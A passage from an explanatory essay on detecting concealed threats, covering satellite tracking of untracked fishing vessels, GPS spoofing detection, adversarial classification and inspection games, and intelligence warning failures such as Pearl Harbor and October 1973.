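If the sensors miss threats independently, requiring two of the five to respond catches more threats than a single sensor and raises fewer false alarms. But when the same disguise defeats all five, acting on a response from any one of them brings nearly five times as many false alarms and no extra detections. Before buying another sensor, a monitor should therefore check whether the disguise that defeats the present ones would defeat the new one too. Five programs that all analyse a ship's AIS broadcasts, for example, would be defeated by the same disguise.

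A mismatch between readings from different kinds of sensors can also reveal concealment. A ship that switches off its transponder disappears from AIS, but its hull still reflects radar. A radar detection with no matching broadcast is more informative than a missing broadcast alone, because it shows that a ship was there.

### Finding ships that do not broadcast

Paolo and colleagues used this disagreement to map fishing along the world's coasts. Their radar images, from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, cover a given stretch of coastal water about every six days and work at night and through cloud. The software flagged a point in an image as a possible vessel if its brightness $x$ was far above that of the surrounding sea:

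$$x>\mu+n\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of the surroundings, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and the researchers set $n$ between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period. A neural network, a model trained on labelled images, then discarded false detections and estimated each object's length. Another network used a vessel's length and surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port, to predict whether it was fishing, and was right about 90 per cent of the time on test data.

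The researchers then matched these vessels to AIS broadcasts. Ships rarely broadcast at the exact moment of an image, so the researchers used a year of ship movements to calculate where each broadcasting ship probably was when the satellite passed. They scored every possible pairing by multiplying three factors: the probability that the ship was at the detected spot, the probability that radar would detect a ship of its size there, and a measure of how well the two lengths agreed. They set the minimum score so that the number of matches equalled the number of broadcasting ships that radar should have detected. They counted unmatched vessels as not publicly tracked.

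About three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were in this group, compared with only 21 to 30 per cent of other vessels. In AIS data alone, Europe and Asia appear to fish about equally, but 70 per cent of the fishing vessels detected by radar were in Asia. The densest fishing in the world from 2017 to 2019 was west of the Korean Peninsula, in an area missing from earlier maps. Fishing there peaked every May, when China bans fishing in its own waters.

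The share is lower on parts of the open ocean. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* estimates that, in late 2019 and early 2020, vessels without AIS accounted for about 35 per cent of longline fishing north of Madagascar and 10 per cent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

Newer data show that many industrial fishing vessels near coasts still go untracked. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (2025) found industrial fishing vessels in 47 per cent of coastal marine protected areas between 2022 and 2024, and 67 per cent of the detections had no matching track. The untracked share was 80 per cent in areas in the strictest management category.

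That figure represents few ships, so it does not imply widespread poaching with transponders switched off. Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025), in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, counted one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres where industrial fishing is banned, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. Both findings can be true if most captains stay away and those who enter are less likely to broadcast their position.

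Radar still misses many vessels. Paolo and colleagues could not detect most vessels shorter than 15 metres, and their method works less well in rough seas and when ships are less than a kilometre apart. They excluded waters within a kilometre of shore, and Sentinel-1 does not cover most of the open ocean. Seguin and Mouillot, in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, add that radar misses a significant portion of vessels between 15 and 30 metres. A ship can also enter and leave an area between two satellite passes, and radar cannot identify a ship by name.

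Other sensors fill some of these gaps. Global Fishing Watch's *In landmark year for ocean transparency* (2026) reports that adding optical satellite images has tripled its capacity to detect vessels and revealed boats that radar had missed. Cloud and darkness obstruct optical cameras but not radar, so the misses they cause are independent of radar's. Small boats are harder to find with either sensor, so for the smallest boats the benefit is less than multiplying the two sensors' miss rates suggests.

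Satellites can also locate ships by the radio signals from their navigation and communication equipment. A captain loses little by switching off AIS, but sailing without any of this equipment is dangerous. The signals do not identify the ship, so *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of matching them to AIS tracks. The best was a simple rule that chose the track nearest in space and time. When several ships were possible, it picked the right one 90 per cent of the time. It also gave a ship without AIS a more suspicious score than a tracked ship in about 90 per cent of comparisons. However, the researchers had no real radio data, so they simulated it by adding random errors to the positions of cargo ships with clean AIS records. Ships that try to deceive the monitor may be much harder to match.

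### Exposing false positions

A false position is harder to notice than a missing one because the monitor still receives a normal-looking signal. Grimm and colleagues cite a Malaysian-flagged tanker that disguised its location in 2023 while loading Iranian oil in violation of US sanctions. Sometimes the deception comes from outside the ship, when a transmitter overpowers GPS satellite signals and every receiver in the area calculates a wrong position.

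Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, detect this regional interference through features it cannot avoid. Whatever equipment the culprit uses, the interference shifts the apparent positions of many ships at once within a limited area and makes them seem to move in impossible ways. The researchers looked for ships that appeared to be on land, to exceed 60 knots or to be more than 5 kilometres from where their previous movement would have taken them. They counted an episode only if at least 70 per cent of the reports in half an hour were anomalous, then checked whether other ships nearby showed the same pattern. Among more than 367,000 vessels tracked over the winter of 2024–25, they found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 with strong evidence of false GPS signals.

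The method does not cover a ship that falsifies only its own position, since no neighbours are affected. If its invented route is also plausible, the monitor needs radar or another independent sensor. Errors in AIS data also cause false alarms. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which searches AIS data for similar patterns, flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be such errors.

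### Slowness as a cost of hiding

The square-root law also helps the monitor, because an adversary who wants to remain hidden must act slowly. In the earlier example, where a harmful act had an average likelihood ratio of 2, an operation of 1,000 acts needed 50 million acts of cover. A network that handles 10,000 acts a day would take 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, to provide that cover. If better sensors raise the ratio to 5, it would take about 55 years. Even if the monitor never catches anyone, an intruder who could have copied 1,000 files in an afternoon must spread the work over many years to stay hidden.

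This benefit depends on how long the monitor keeps its records. If it deletes them every 30 days and examines each month separately, the intruder can hide about 77 acts a month and finish in 13 months, at the same small risk each month. The formula also assumes that the monitor makes the best possible use of its records. If it doesn't, an intruder who knows of the weakness can go faster.

North Korean infiltrators seem to sacrifice speed to avoid detection. An Exabeam researcher told a security conference that they typically work "low-and-slow" because they want to keep their jobs for months or years, according to TechTarget.

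Evidence that monitoring reduces harm at sea is suggestive but weaker. Grist's *The ocean is awash in data. The challenge is seeing what matters*, a sponsored article, reports that tracking data and satellite analysis revealed 14 longliners in a Panamanian protected area where fishing is prohibited. Large seizures followed, and an official at the environment ministry says that vessel activity there has since fallen substantially, though some of the vessels may just be hiding better. The reserves in Raynor and colleagues' study may also be nearly empty because governments often place reserves where few boats wanted to fish anyway. Seguin and Mouillot find that the absence of industrial fishing depends more on a reserve's location than on its level of protection.

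### Harms that need only one act

An adversary who needs only one act has no reason to slow down, and one who does not mind being caught afterwards has little reason to hide. Optimists reply that a harmful act usually follows several others. An intruder has to find a target, get in, locate the data and take it out, and Bianco wants defenders to watch for behaviour at every step. If five preparatory steps each have a 30 per cent chance of raising an alarm, and those chances are independent, the monitor gets at least one warning in 83 per cent of cases. But an intruder skilled enough to hide one step will probably hide the others too. The alarm must also come early enough for someone to act on it.

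The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after false GPS signals led it off course, and stayed there for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found the same interference at the same place in data from January, and argue that their system could have identified the danger in advance. A warning about the area would have been useful even without predicting which ship would run aground, or when. But the researchers made the connection after the grounding, and whoever ran the transmitter had made little effort to hide it.

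The reply is weakest against insiders who already have access. Bianco himself makes an exception for data that someone copies from a local drive and carries out on a USB stick, which needs no network connection. An employee who copies one secret file their job allows them to open skips most of the preparatory steps, and the copy may look like thousands of others made that day. The theft must still have some effect to be worth committing, but the first visible trace may be a rival using the file.

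## The view that detection must be designed as a contest with an opponent who responds

The total variation bound treats the distribution of observations under a threat as fixed. In practice, that distribution depends on the detector, because adversaries who learn what raises an alarm stop doing it. Researchers who study this problem therefore want the detector that will work best after the opponent has responded to it, rather than the one that is most accurate on past data.

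Retraining on newer data solves only part of the problem. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, point out that methods for handling drift account for data changing over time but ignore that the change depends on the detector. A filter retrained on this month's spam is accurate again on past data, but spammers will have adapted to it by next month.

### An opponent who pays for each change

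Dalvi and colleagues model detection as a game. Spammers start with a message they want to deliver, and every feature they change reduces what they gain from delivering it. They look for the set of changes that gets the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and make those changes only if the loss is less than a delivered message is worth. For example, a spammer will not alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells the product.

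The filter in their experiments, a *naive Bayes* classifier, treats words as independent indicators. It adds up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios and flags a message when the total exceeds a threshold. If a message is 3 points over the threshold and each harmless-looking word lowers the total by 0.5, the spammer has to add six such words.

To allow for this, the monitor needs the probability of each message after disguise. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a spammer starts with message $x$, and $A(x)$ the message that the spammer then sends. The probability that the filter receives a spam message $x'$ is

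$$P_A(x')=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x)$$

A harmless-looking message therefore becomes suspicious if it is the cheapest disguise for many common spam messages.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. The researchers then simulated spammers who could add up to 20 words to each message, and the same filter missed all 481. A filter built with the formula above missed 93 and raised no false alarms. When the simulated spammers replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the redesigned one missed 164.

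These results are a best case, because the redesigned filter faced the opponent it was built for. Dalvi and colleagues gave each side full knowledge of the other's costs, and the spammers assumed that nobody had adapted the filter to them. When both sides kept adapting, they never settled on a stable pair of strategies.

### Moving the threshold

Spammers can change their messages while legitimate senders carry on as before, but in *strategic classification* everyone subject to a decision may respond to it, including people with nothing to hide. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices children from homes with many books do well. If the school selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

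In their model, the decision-maker publishes a rule, and a person with features $x$ moves to the features $x'$ that bring the largest gain after costs:

$$x'=\arg\max_{y}\,\big[f(y)-c(x,y)\big]$$

Here $f(y)$ is the value of the decision a person with features $y$ receives, and $c(x,y)$ is the cost of changing those features from $x$ to $y$.

Suppose that passing is worth 1, failing is worth 0, and each unit a person moves up a scale subtracts 0.5. Moving 2 units cancels the value of passing, so everyone less than 2 units below the threshold will move up to it. If only people at 10 or above should pass and the threshold is 10, everyone above 8 will pass. The decision-maker can correct this by raising the threshold to 12, which only people above 10 will find worth reaching.

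The rule is accurate again, but it now burdens honest people. Someone whose true value is 10.5 would have passed without spending anything and now has to spend 0.75 to reach 12. In threat detection, harmless people usually do not know the rule or see no reason to adjust to it, so they stay where they are, and all those between 10 and 12 raise false alarms. If 5 per cent of harmless cases lie in that range, the false-positive rate rises by 5 percentage points.

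With many features, the monitor should rely most on those that are hard to fake. Bianco's pyramid rests on the same idea, but here the detector's design takes the costs of faking into account. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule for *separable* costs, where the cost of a move is the value of the end point minus the value of the starting point, or zero if the difference is negative. The cost of buying 50 more books fits this form. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them.

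Giving little weight to easily faked features also discards information. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, argue that a decision-maker who can check some claims can avoid this loss. In their example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting the loan is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so a caught applicant ends up 2 worse off than a successful one. If the lender detects 5 per cent of false asset reports, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 plus 0.05 × 2, or 0.3, so the applicant lies. At 40 per cent, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The lender can then keep using asset reports, which helps honest applicants who have assets.

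### The inspection game

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's lender faces a version of the *inspection game*, which researchers developed during the Cold War for monitoring arms-control treaties. Someone gains $G$ from a violation that goes undetected and loses $L$ if caught. The monitor inspects with probability $q$, and an inspection finds a violation with probability $d$. The violator is then caught with probability $qd$, and the expected gain from violating is

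$$(1-qd)\,G-qd\,L$$

Violating does not pay if this is zero or less, which requires

$$q\ge\frac{G}{d\,(G+L)}$$

With a gain of 1, a loss of 9 and a detection probability of 0.5, the monitor has to inspect at least 20 per cent of cases. The required share rises quickly as inspections become less effective.

| Probability that an inspection finds the violation | Share of cases the monitor must inspect |
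|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.05 | impossible |

When the detection probability $d$ is below 0.1, no inspection rate deters, because even someone who knows that an inspection is coming expects to gain. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the same formula in other symbols but exclude this range by assumption. This range matters most for a monitor facing concealment, because a good disguise lowers $d$.

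Heavier penalties could compensate for a low chance of detection. At a detection probability of 0.05, inspecting everyone would deter if the loss were at least 19. But inspectors also accuse innocent people, and heavier penalties do those people more harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a company that does not bear this harm prefers severe penalties with little detection, whereas a planner concerned with everyone's welfare prefers milder penalties with more detection.

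Penalties have another weakness if the inspector decides case by case whether an inspection is worthwhile. Once violations become rare, inspections cost more than they bring in, so the inspector stops and violating becomes attractive again. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives the equilibrium share of violators as $k/r$ when inspections always succeed, where $k$ is the cost of an inspection and $r$ is the inspector's reward for catching a violator. If $k$ is 1 and $r$ is 10, then 10 per cent of people violate, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty only reduces how often the inspector inspects. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit the political scientist George Tsebelis with applying this reasoning to criminal justice.

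The monitor can escape this balance by announcing an inspection rate in advance and keeping to it even when violations are rare. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership and show that it can benefit the inspector. An inspectorate whose budget depends on the number of violators it catches will find this commitment hard to keep.

### Why the date should be unpredictable

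A monitor can announce how often it inspects without announcing when. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyses an inspector who has only a few inspections to spread over many periods, and an opponent who can count them. One application is the gradual theft of enough nuclear material for a bomb.

His formulas give a simple result for one inspection in two days, if an inspection always finds a violation in progress and the gain and loss are again 1 and 9. A fixed date fails, since the violator uses the other day. Tossing a fair coin is not much better. Half of the time the inspector comes on the first day, and the violator, who has seen the visit, is free to act on the second. The best plan is to inspect on the first day with a probability of only 1/11 and otherwise on the second. Violating on the first day then brings an expected gain of

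$$\frac{10}{11}\times 1-\frac{1}{11}\times 9=\frac{1}{11}$$

and waiting brings the same, because there is a 1/11 chance that the inspector will already have come. If the inspector commits to this plan, the opponent obeys the rules for as long as the inspection is still to come, and violates only in that one case out of eleven.

An inspection deters violations only until the opponent has seen it happen. With a single inspection for ten days, the inspector's best plan is to save it for the last day in 10 cases out of 19. In the other 9, the inspection comes earlier, and the opponent sees it and then violates. Random timing is therefore a poor substitute for having enough inspections. It works better if the opponent cannot tell whether the inspector has been, so the patrol in Tuvalu had reason to hide its position.

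The inspector's best plan also does not depend on how many violations have already gone undetected, so the inspector can follow it despite never learning what happened on days without an inspection.

### Rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* describes a trial with police in Rajasthan, India, that tested unpredictability. Researchers randomly chose 123 of 183 police stations to run breath-test checkpoints, and the rest carried on as usual. Some of the 123 kept their checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three locations.

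Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, report that rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. They also found clear evidence that drivers learned where the police were and responded. According to the trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017), *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, the reductions cover a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it.

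The police did not work out their schedule by solving a game. The researchers used the results to fit a model of how drivers learn, then used the model to work out a better policy, in which half of the checks take place on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with. If police check only the roads where past offences were most common, drivers can avoid them by taking other roads.

The trial supports rotation, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from surprise, because a rotating checkpoint also reaches drivers on more roads. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a review of the trial, reports larger reductions, of 29 to 30 per cent, and notes signs that daytime accidents rose where checkpoints rotated. Some drinking and driving may have moved to other hours.

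### Decoys set by the monitor

Adversaries use decoys to distract a monitor, and a monitor can use them too. A *honeypot* is a computer or service that exists only to attract attackers. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so contact with it can have a much higher likelihood ratio than the same act elsewhere on the network.

Suppose a company mixes 20 decoy files with 100 real ones and an intruder cannot tell them apart. An intruder who opens ten files at random has about an 85 per cent chance of opening at least one decoy, and one who opens a single file has a one in six chance. If a successful theft gains the intruder 1 and opening a decoy loses 9, even stealing a single file is unprofitable on average, although nobody inspects anything. Decoys therefore partly address harms that need only one act, but they do not help against an employee who already knows which file is real.

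Decoys on the open internet give weaker evidence, because automated programs contact every machine they can find. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (Möller, 2025) describes MADCAT, a network of simple decoy sensors run by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and reports that small test deployments recorded hundreds of thousands of events a day. Attackers also learn to recognise decoys whose configuration never changes, and some attack tools check for them automatically.

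Möller proposes a system that watches a visitor's first contact and creates a more elaborate decoy only for visitors who seem worth studying. He has built a prototype of the part that makes this decision but has not tested it at scale. The prototype learns to favor visitors who generate many log entries. Möller points out that a crude but noisy attacker could exploit this, while a careful one could attract less attention.

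### When the monitor does not know the costs

All these calculations depend on what the opponent gains and loses, which monitors seldom know. Dalvi and colleagues concede this and hope a rough guess will be enough.

Hardt and colleagues tested how rough the guess about what spammers can easily change can be. They took 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and divided 15 features into those that are easy to change and those that are hard. Adding words was easy, but removing a web address was hard because the spam might depend on it. They then simulated spammers for whom the difficulty of changes differed from what the detector assumed, both in how hard the features were to change relative to each other and in how fast the difficulty rose with larger changes. Their detector still outperformed a standard one, even when the spammers changed their reviews only slightly.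 This is encouraging, but random errors in a list of known features are a mild test, because a real spammer might find a disguise that uses a feature nobody put on the list.

Monitors can also learn from their own audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti compare an auditor who has to learn how much people gain from cheating with one who knows it from the start. The learner's total extra loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds if the gains vary smoothly between people, and somewhat faster if many people have exactly the same gain. In both cases the average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. A lender with thousands of applications can learn this way, unlike a monitor that meets one serious attack in several years.

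The detection probability is just as hard to establish, because inspectors do not know how many violations they miss. In the earlier example, if they believe that $d$ is 0.5 when it is 0.25, they will inspect 20 per cent of cases, although deterrence requires 40 per cent.

### Adversaries who are hard to deter

Some adversaries have little to lose. If $L$ is zero, the formula requires $qd$ to equal 1, so detection must be certain to deter them. A hacker in a country that will not extradite comes close to this, but may still lose tools, accounts and months of work if detected. Others, such as an attacker who expects to die, may not count any loss at all. Against them, the inspection rate affects only the share of attacks stopped.

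Another objection is that ordinary offenders do not calculate. Kolokoltsov and colleagues instead model people who copy whoever around them seems to be doing better. Violators do better on average when the inspection rate is below the threshold in the formula, so violations spread below that threshold and decline above it, even though nobody works out the odds. The Rajasthan drivers are evidence of such learning. But copying takes time and many examples, so this argument applies much better to drunk driving and tax fraud than to an attack that is the first of its kind.

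People also differ in how much they would lose if caught. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best single audit rate deters those with the most to lose and allows some cheating by the rest, because catching everyone would cost more than it is worth. Some remaining fraud therefore does not prove that the audits have failed.

### Whether to keep the rule secret

Monitors often respond to gaming by keeping their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this will last, since rules leak and outsiders can infer them from the decisions they see. Earlier work assumed that attackers know the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek call this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, but they show that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a *linear* classifier, one that adds up weighted features, to get past it. They demonstrated this on spam data. More complicated detectors may be harder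 to reconstruct, but their result does not establish how much harder.

The contest view therefore favours rules that still work when the opponent knows them, such as raising a threshold by the distance people are willing to move, or publishing an inspection rate. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may be necessary when every rule that works in public is much less accurate than a hidden one.

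Random inspections and decoys still depend on keeping the inspection dates and the identity of the decoys secret. An opponent who probes the system learns less about a date the monitor has not yet drawn than about a fixed rule. If a list of dates or decoys leaks, the monitor can draw a new one without redesigning the detector.

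## The view that warning needs judgement and societies need resilience

Historians who study surprise attacks often find that someone had collected the evidence in time. Many conclude that a better detector would have helped less than expected, because a government can receive a correct warning and still fail to act on it. On this view, detectors should inform human judgement, and protection should not depend on their raising an alarm.

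### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, gave the field its basic terms in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her book on why the Japanese attack of December 1941 took the United States by surprise. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), her answer was that the Americans missed the signals amid the noise. Signals are the pieces of evidence that point to the coming attack, and noise is all the other evidence, including signs of attacks that never come. The two are easy to tell apart once the attack has happened.

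Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes how much evidence the Americans had before the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 27 November the navy warned that Japan might make an aggressive move in any direction, but its analysts in Hawaii expected an assault on British Malaya. The Japanese fleet then sailed in radio silence while land stations sent false traffic. A US naval intelligence officer saw no warning in the silence and assumed that the carriers were still in home waters. About an hour before the attack, radar on Oahu picked up a group of aircraft. The officer on duty took them for American bombers arriving from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

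Some writers blame a lack of imagination. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) says senior officers in 1941 refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because it seemed too improbable. But according to Copple, earlier naval war games had opened with such an attack, and an admiral in Hawaii had warned of one in December 1940. Both accounts may be true of different officers, but Copple's evidence suggests people can imagine an attack in detail and still fail to recognise it when it comes.

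Collecting more information can make threats harder to recognise. *Global Data Shock* argues that wider access to information can greatly worsen the ratio of signal to noise, making deception easier. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, warns that AI programs can now run thousands of false online personas and produce fake satellite images, and that this false material enters the data that military AI systems analyse. He wants trained people on the ground to supply observations that analysts can use to check those systems.

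### From evidence to action

Noticing a threat is only the first step towards stopping it. Copple takes from the strategist Thomas Mahnken a chain of four steps. The intelligence service has to observe the enemy's action, analysts have to interpret it correctly, leaders have to decide to act, and they have to choose the right action. Suppose each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then succeeds in

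$$0.8^4\approx 41\%$$

of cases. Perfect sensors would raise this only to $0.8^3$, or 51 per cent.

The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), attributes major failures of warning mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He also expects little from reorganisation. After the war of October 1973, reformers proposed that Israel create a central evaluation unit, appoint an intelligence adviser to the prime minister and strengthen research in the foreign ministry. Betts notes that the United States already had an equivalent of each, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

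Correcting one error may also encourage the opposite one. Betts reports that American intelligence failed over Cyprus in 1974 partly because leaders habitually followed the latest raw reports. The failure in October 1973 came largely from people disregarding raw indicators because finished assessments had played down the chance of war.

In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people hold back until they are certain the decisive moment has come, and by then they have usually missed it (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

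A forecaster can have a good record and still miss the most important events. Betts repeats the story of a British official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and claimed to have been wrong only twice. That made him right about 96 per cent of the time, but he missed both world wars. A correct warning can also look wrong, because an attacker who learns that he has lost surprise may call off the attack.

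Betts calls intelligence failures inevitable, meaning that some will always occur. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the resulting paradox that accurate signals are always present before a major failure, yet nobody can prevent every failure. Many warnings do succeed. According to Copple, American and British intelligence warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, and field hospitals that appeared near the border confirmed the warning days before the invasion began. The invasion still surprised Germany and France, which had refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes a spectrum of outcomes between full success and complete failure, which suits a case like this better than calling it one or the other.

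### Deceiving people through what they trust

Heuer (1981) writes in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that reinforcing what a target already believes is far easier than changing it. Analysts form a first impression when the evidence is poor, and later reports arrive one at a time, each too weak to overturn it. Ten weak reports could add up to strong evidence, but an analyst who explains away each one has in effect given every report a likelihood ratio of 1. An American review of the 1973 failure found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with those of the day before, without reconsidering the evidence as a whole.

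Heuer relies mostly on laboratory experiments. He concedes that it is hard to show that a particular bias caused a particular historical misjudgement, though when he taught these findings to experienced analysts, they recognised them from their work.

A source the target trusts is especially valuable to a deceiver. During the Second World War, British intelligence secretly controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. Heuer recounts that the Germans refused to believe the man was disloyal, however blatantly he behaved.

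Sensors, like agents, can carry a deception to the enemy. Ryan and Singer (2025) explain in *The Future of Deception in War* that, under US doctrine, the target of a deception is the enemy commander, and the enemy's surveillance system is normally a means of reaching that commander. NATO's principles require a false story that the enemy's sensors can confirm.

The more a monitor trusts an indicator, the more an adversary gains by controlling it. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 10, and the monitor relies on an indicator that appears before 90 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of harmless cases. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 to 0.95, or about 0.105, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 95. The absence of a weaker indicator, which appears before 50 per cent of attacks and in 25 per cent of harmless cases, lowers the odds only to 1 to 15. An attacker who can suppress only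 one of them therefore gains more by suppressing the trusted one. If attackers always do so, its absence is almost no evidence of safety, and the true odds remain close to 1 to 10.

A trusted indicator is not always the best channel for deception. Monitors often trust an indicator because it is hard to fake, and faking it may not be worth the effort. The danger is greatest when monitors trust an indicator only because it has been accurate in the past.

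In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) assembled more than 100 case studies of military operations between 1914 and 1968, looking closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise. Only six of the cases were already labelled as deception when he found them. This approach probably uncovers deceptions that others overlooked, but a researcher who searches harder after a surprise will also find more deception there than elsewhere. Heuer adds that historians are drawn to successful deceptions but not to operations without deception. The literature may therefore make deception look more common than it is.

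A plan can also surprise the defender by being reckless. Brenner quotes the scholar Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier an attack is, the less likely it seems, and the less risky it therefore becomes. Because the defender gives such an attack low prior odds, the attacker may not need to hide much evidence.

### October 1973 and October 2023

Before the war of October 1973, Israel expected 48 hours of unmistakable warning, enough to call up its reserves and bring them to the border. Copple writes that Israeli intelligence relied on an informal checklist, known as "the Concept", by which Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack. Egyptian doctrine also required a war to begin with a bombing campaign, so Israel's head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, watched Egypt's airfields for signs of one.

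Egypt had abandoned that doctrine because it expected unacceptable losses in the air, and it planned to cross the Suez Canal with ground forces first. The trusted indicator therefore misled Israel, although Egypt had not changed its plan to fool anyone watching the airfields. Egypt also used deliberate deception. It had held yearly exercises near the canal since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts had grown used to seeing troops there. About a week before the war, it announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October that it was releasing 20,000 of them.

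Israeli commanders recognised the danger only on 5 October, and Israel began a partial call-up on the morning of the 6th, the day of the attack. Betts reports that Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost credibility after a warning in May proved wrong, and could no longer persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. After the war, an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended reforms to allow more diverse perspectives and dissent in intelligence analysis.

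Fifty years later, on 7 October 2023, the Palestinian armed group Hamas launched thousands of missiles at Israel, broke through the barrier around Gaza and took hostages. Israel already had a report of a Hamas plan for such an attack, known as Jericho Wall. In Copple's brief account, Israeli officials dismissed it 14 months before the attack as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". They thought Hamas was not capable of the operation and assumed that Israel's likely response would deter the group. Copple argues that they overlooked both what Hamas believed it could gain and the possibility that its idea of a rational choice differed from theirs.

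The officials' judgement was disastrously wrong, but the plan was ambiguous evidence. Armed groups draw up plans they never carry out, and a government cannot tell from an undated plan when to mobilise. *The Costly Failures of Intelligence* (2024), an opinion column in CounterPunch, makes the stronger claim that Israel had authoritative knowledge far in advance and could have prevented the attack. Israel's possession of the plan shows that better collection alone would not have been enough, but not that officials could have known the day.

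People disagree about how far Israel's reliance on technical surveillance, such as border sensors and intercepted communications, contributed to the failure. Better sensors would not have corrected a mistaken belief about what Hamas wanted. But officials who trust their sensors can feel safer relying on such a belief, because they expect a clear warning before anything serious happens. The 48-hour assumption of 1973 had reassured officials in the same way, and it rested on doctrine and human reports as well as images, so technology is not the only possible source of this overconfidence.

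Copple sees the same institutional faults in 2023 that the Agranat Commission had tried to correct. That fits Betts's expectation that reforms adopted after a failure will wither. *Enemies of Intelligence*, a CIA review of a later book by Betts, reports his view that better procedures bring only marginal improvement, because failures occur more often among the people who receive intelligence than among those who produce it.

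### Whether AI can improve warning

Machine learning might seem to remedy these habits, because a computer program does not tire of small reports or have a career to protect. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) argues for using it. The study is a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. It draws on published research and on interviews with officials, academics and companies.

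They group existing models by what each one predicts. Some score a country's political instability years ahead; some forecast an uncertain outcome, such as the result of a scheduled election, months ahead; and some predict where an event will happen over days or weeks. As of April 2025, none of these systems could consistently predict a crisis. The authors see more promise in tracking risk indicators across more data than analysts can read, and in working out what might follow immediately after a shock. They compare this to mapping the tinder and predicting the path of a forest fire without knowing when someone will strike the match.

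The study also cites reported successes, including a company's prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks. These successes are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same systems predicted attacks that never happened.

Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, rejects the idea of AI as an oracle. His main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a political disagreement kept American spy planes away from Cuba for 38 days. The Soviet Union had never done anything like placing offensive missiles in Cuba, so CIA analysts, who had no photographs, concluded that it had not done so. He expects a system trained only on historical data to make the same mistake.

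He thinks more data would not fully solve the problem because the future is not determined. Weather forecasting has limits too, but carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. Governments, however, respond to each other's moves and, as Gartzke argued, have often already acted on whatever they can see. Even a machine advanced enough to argue for its own view could be surprised. In a longer article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2025) adds that AI will not stop politicians from distorting intelligence.

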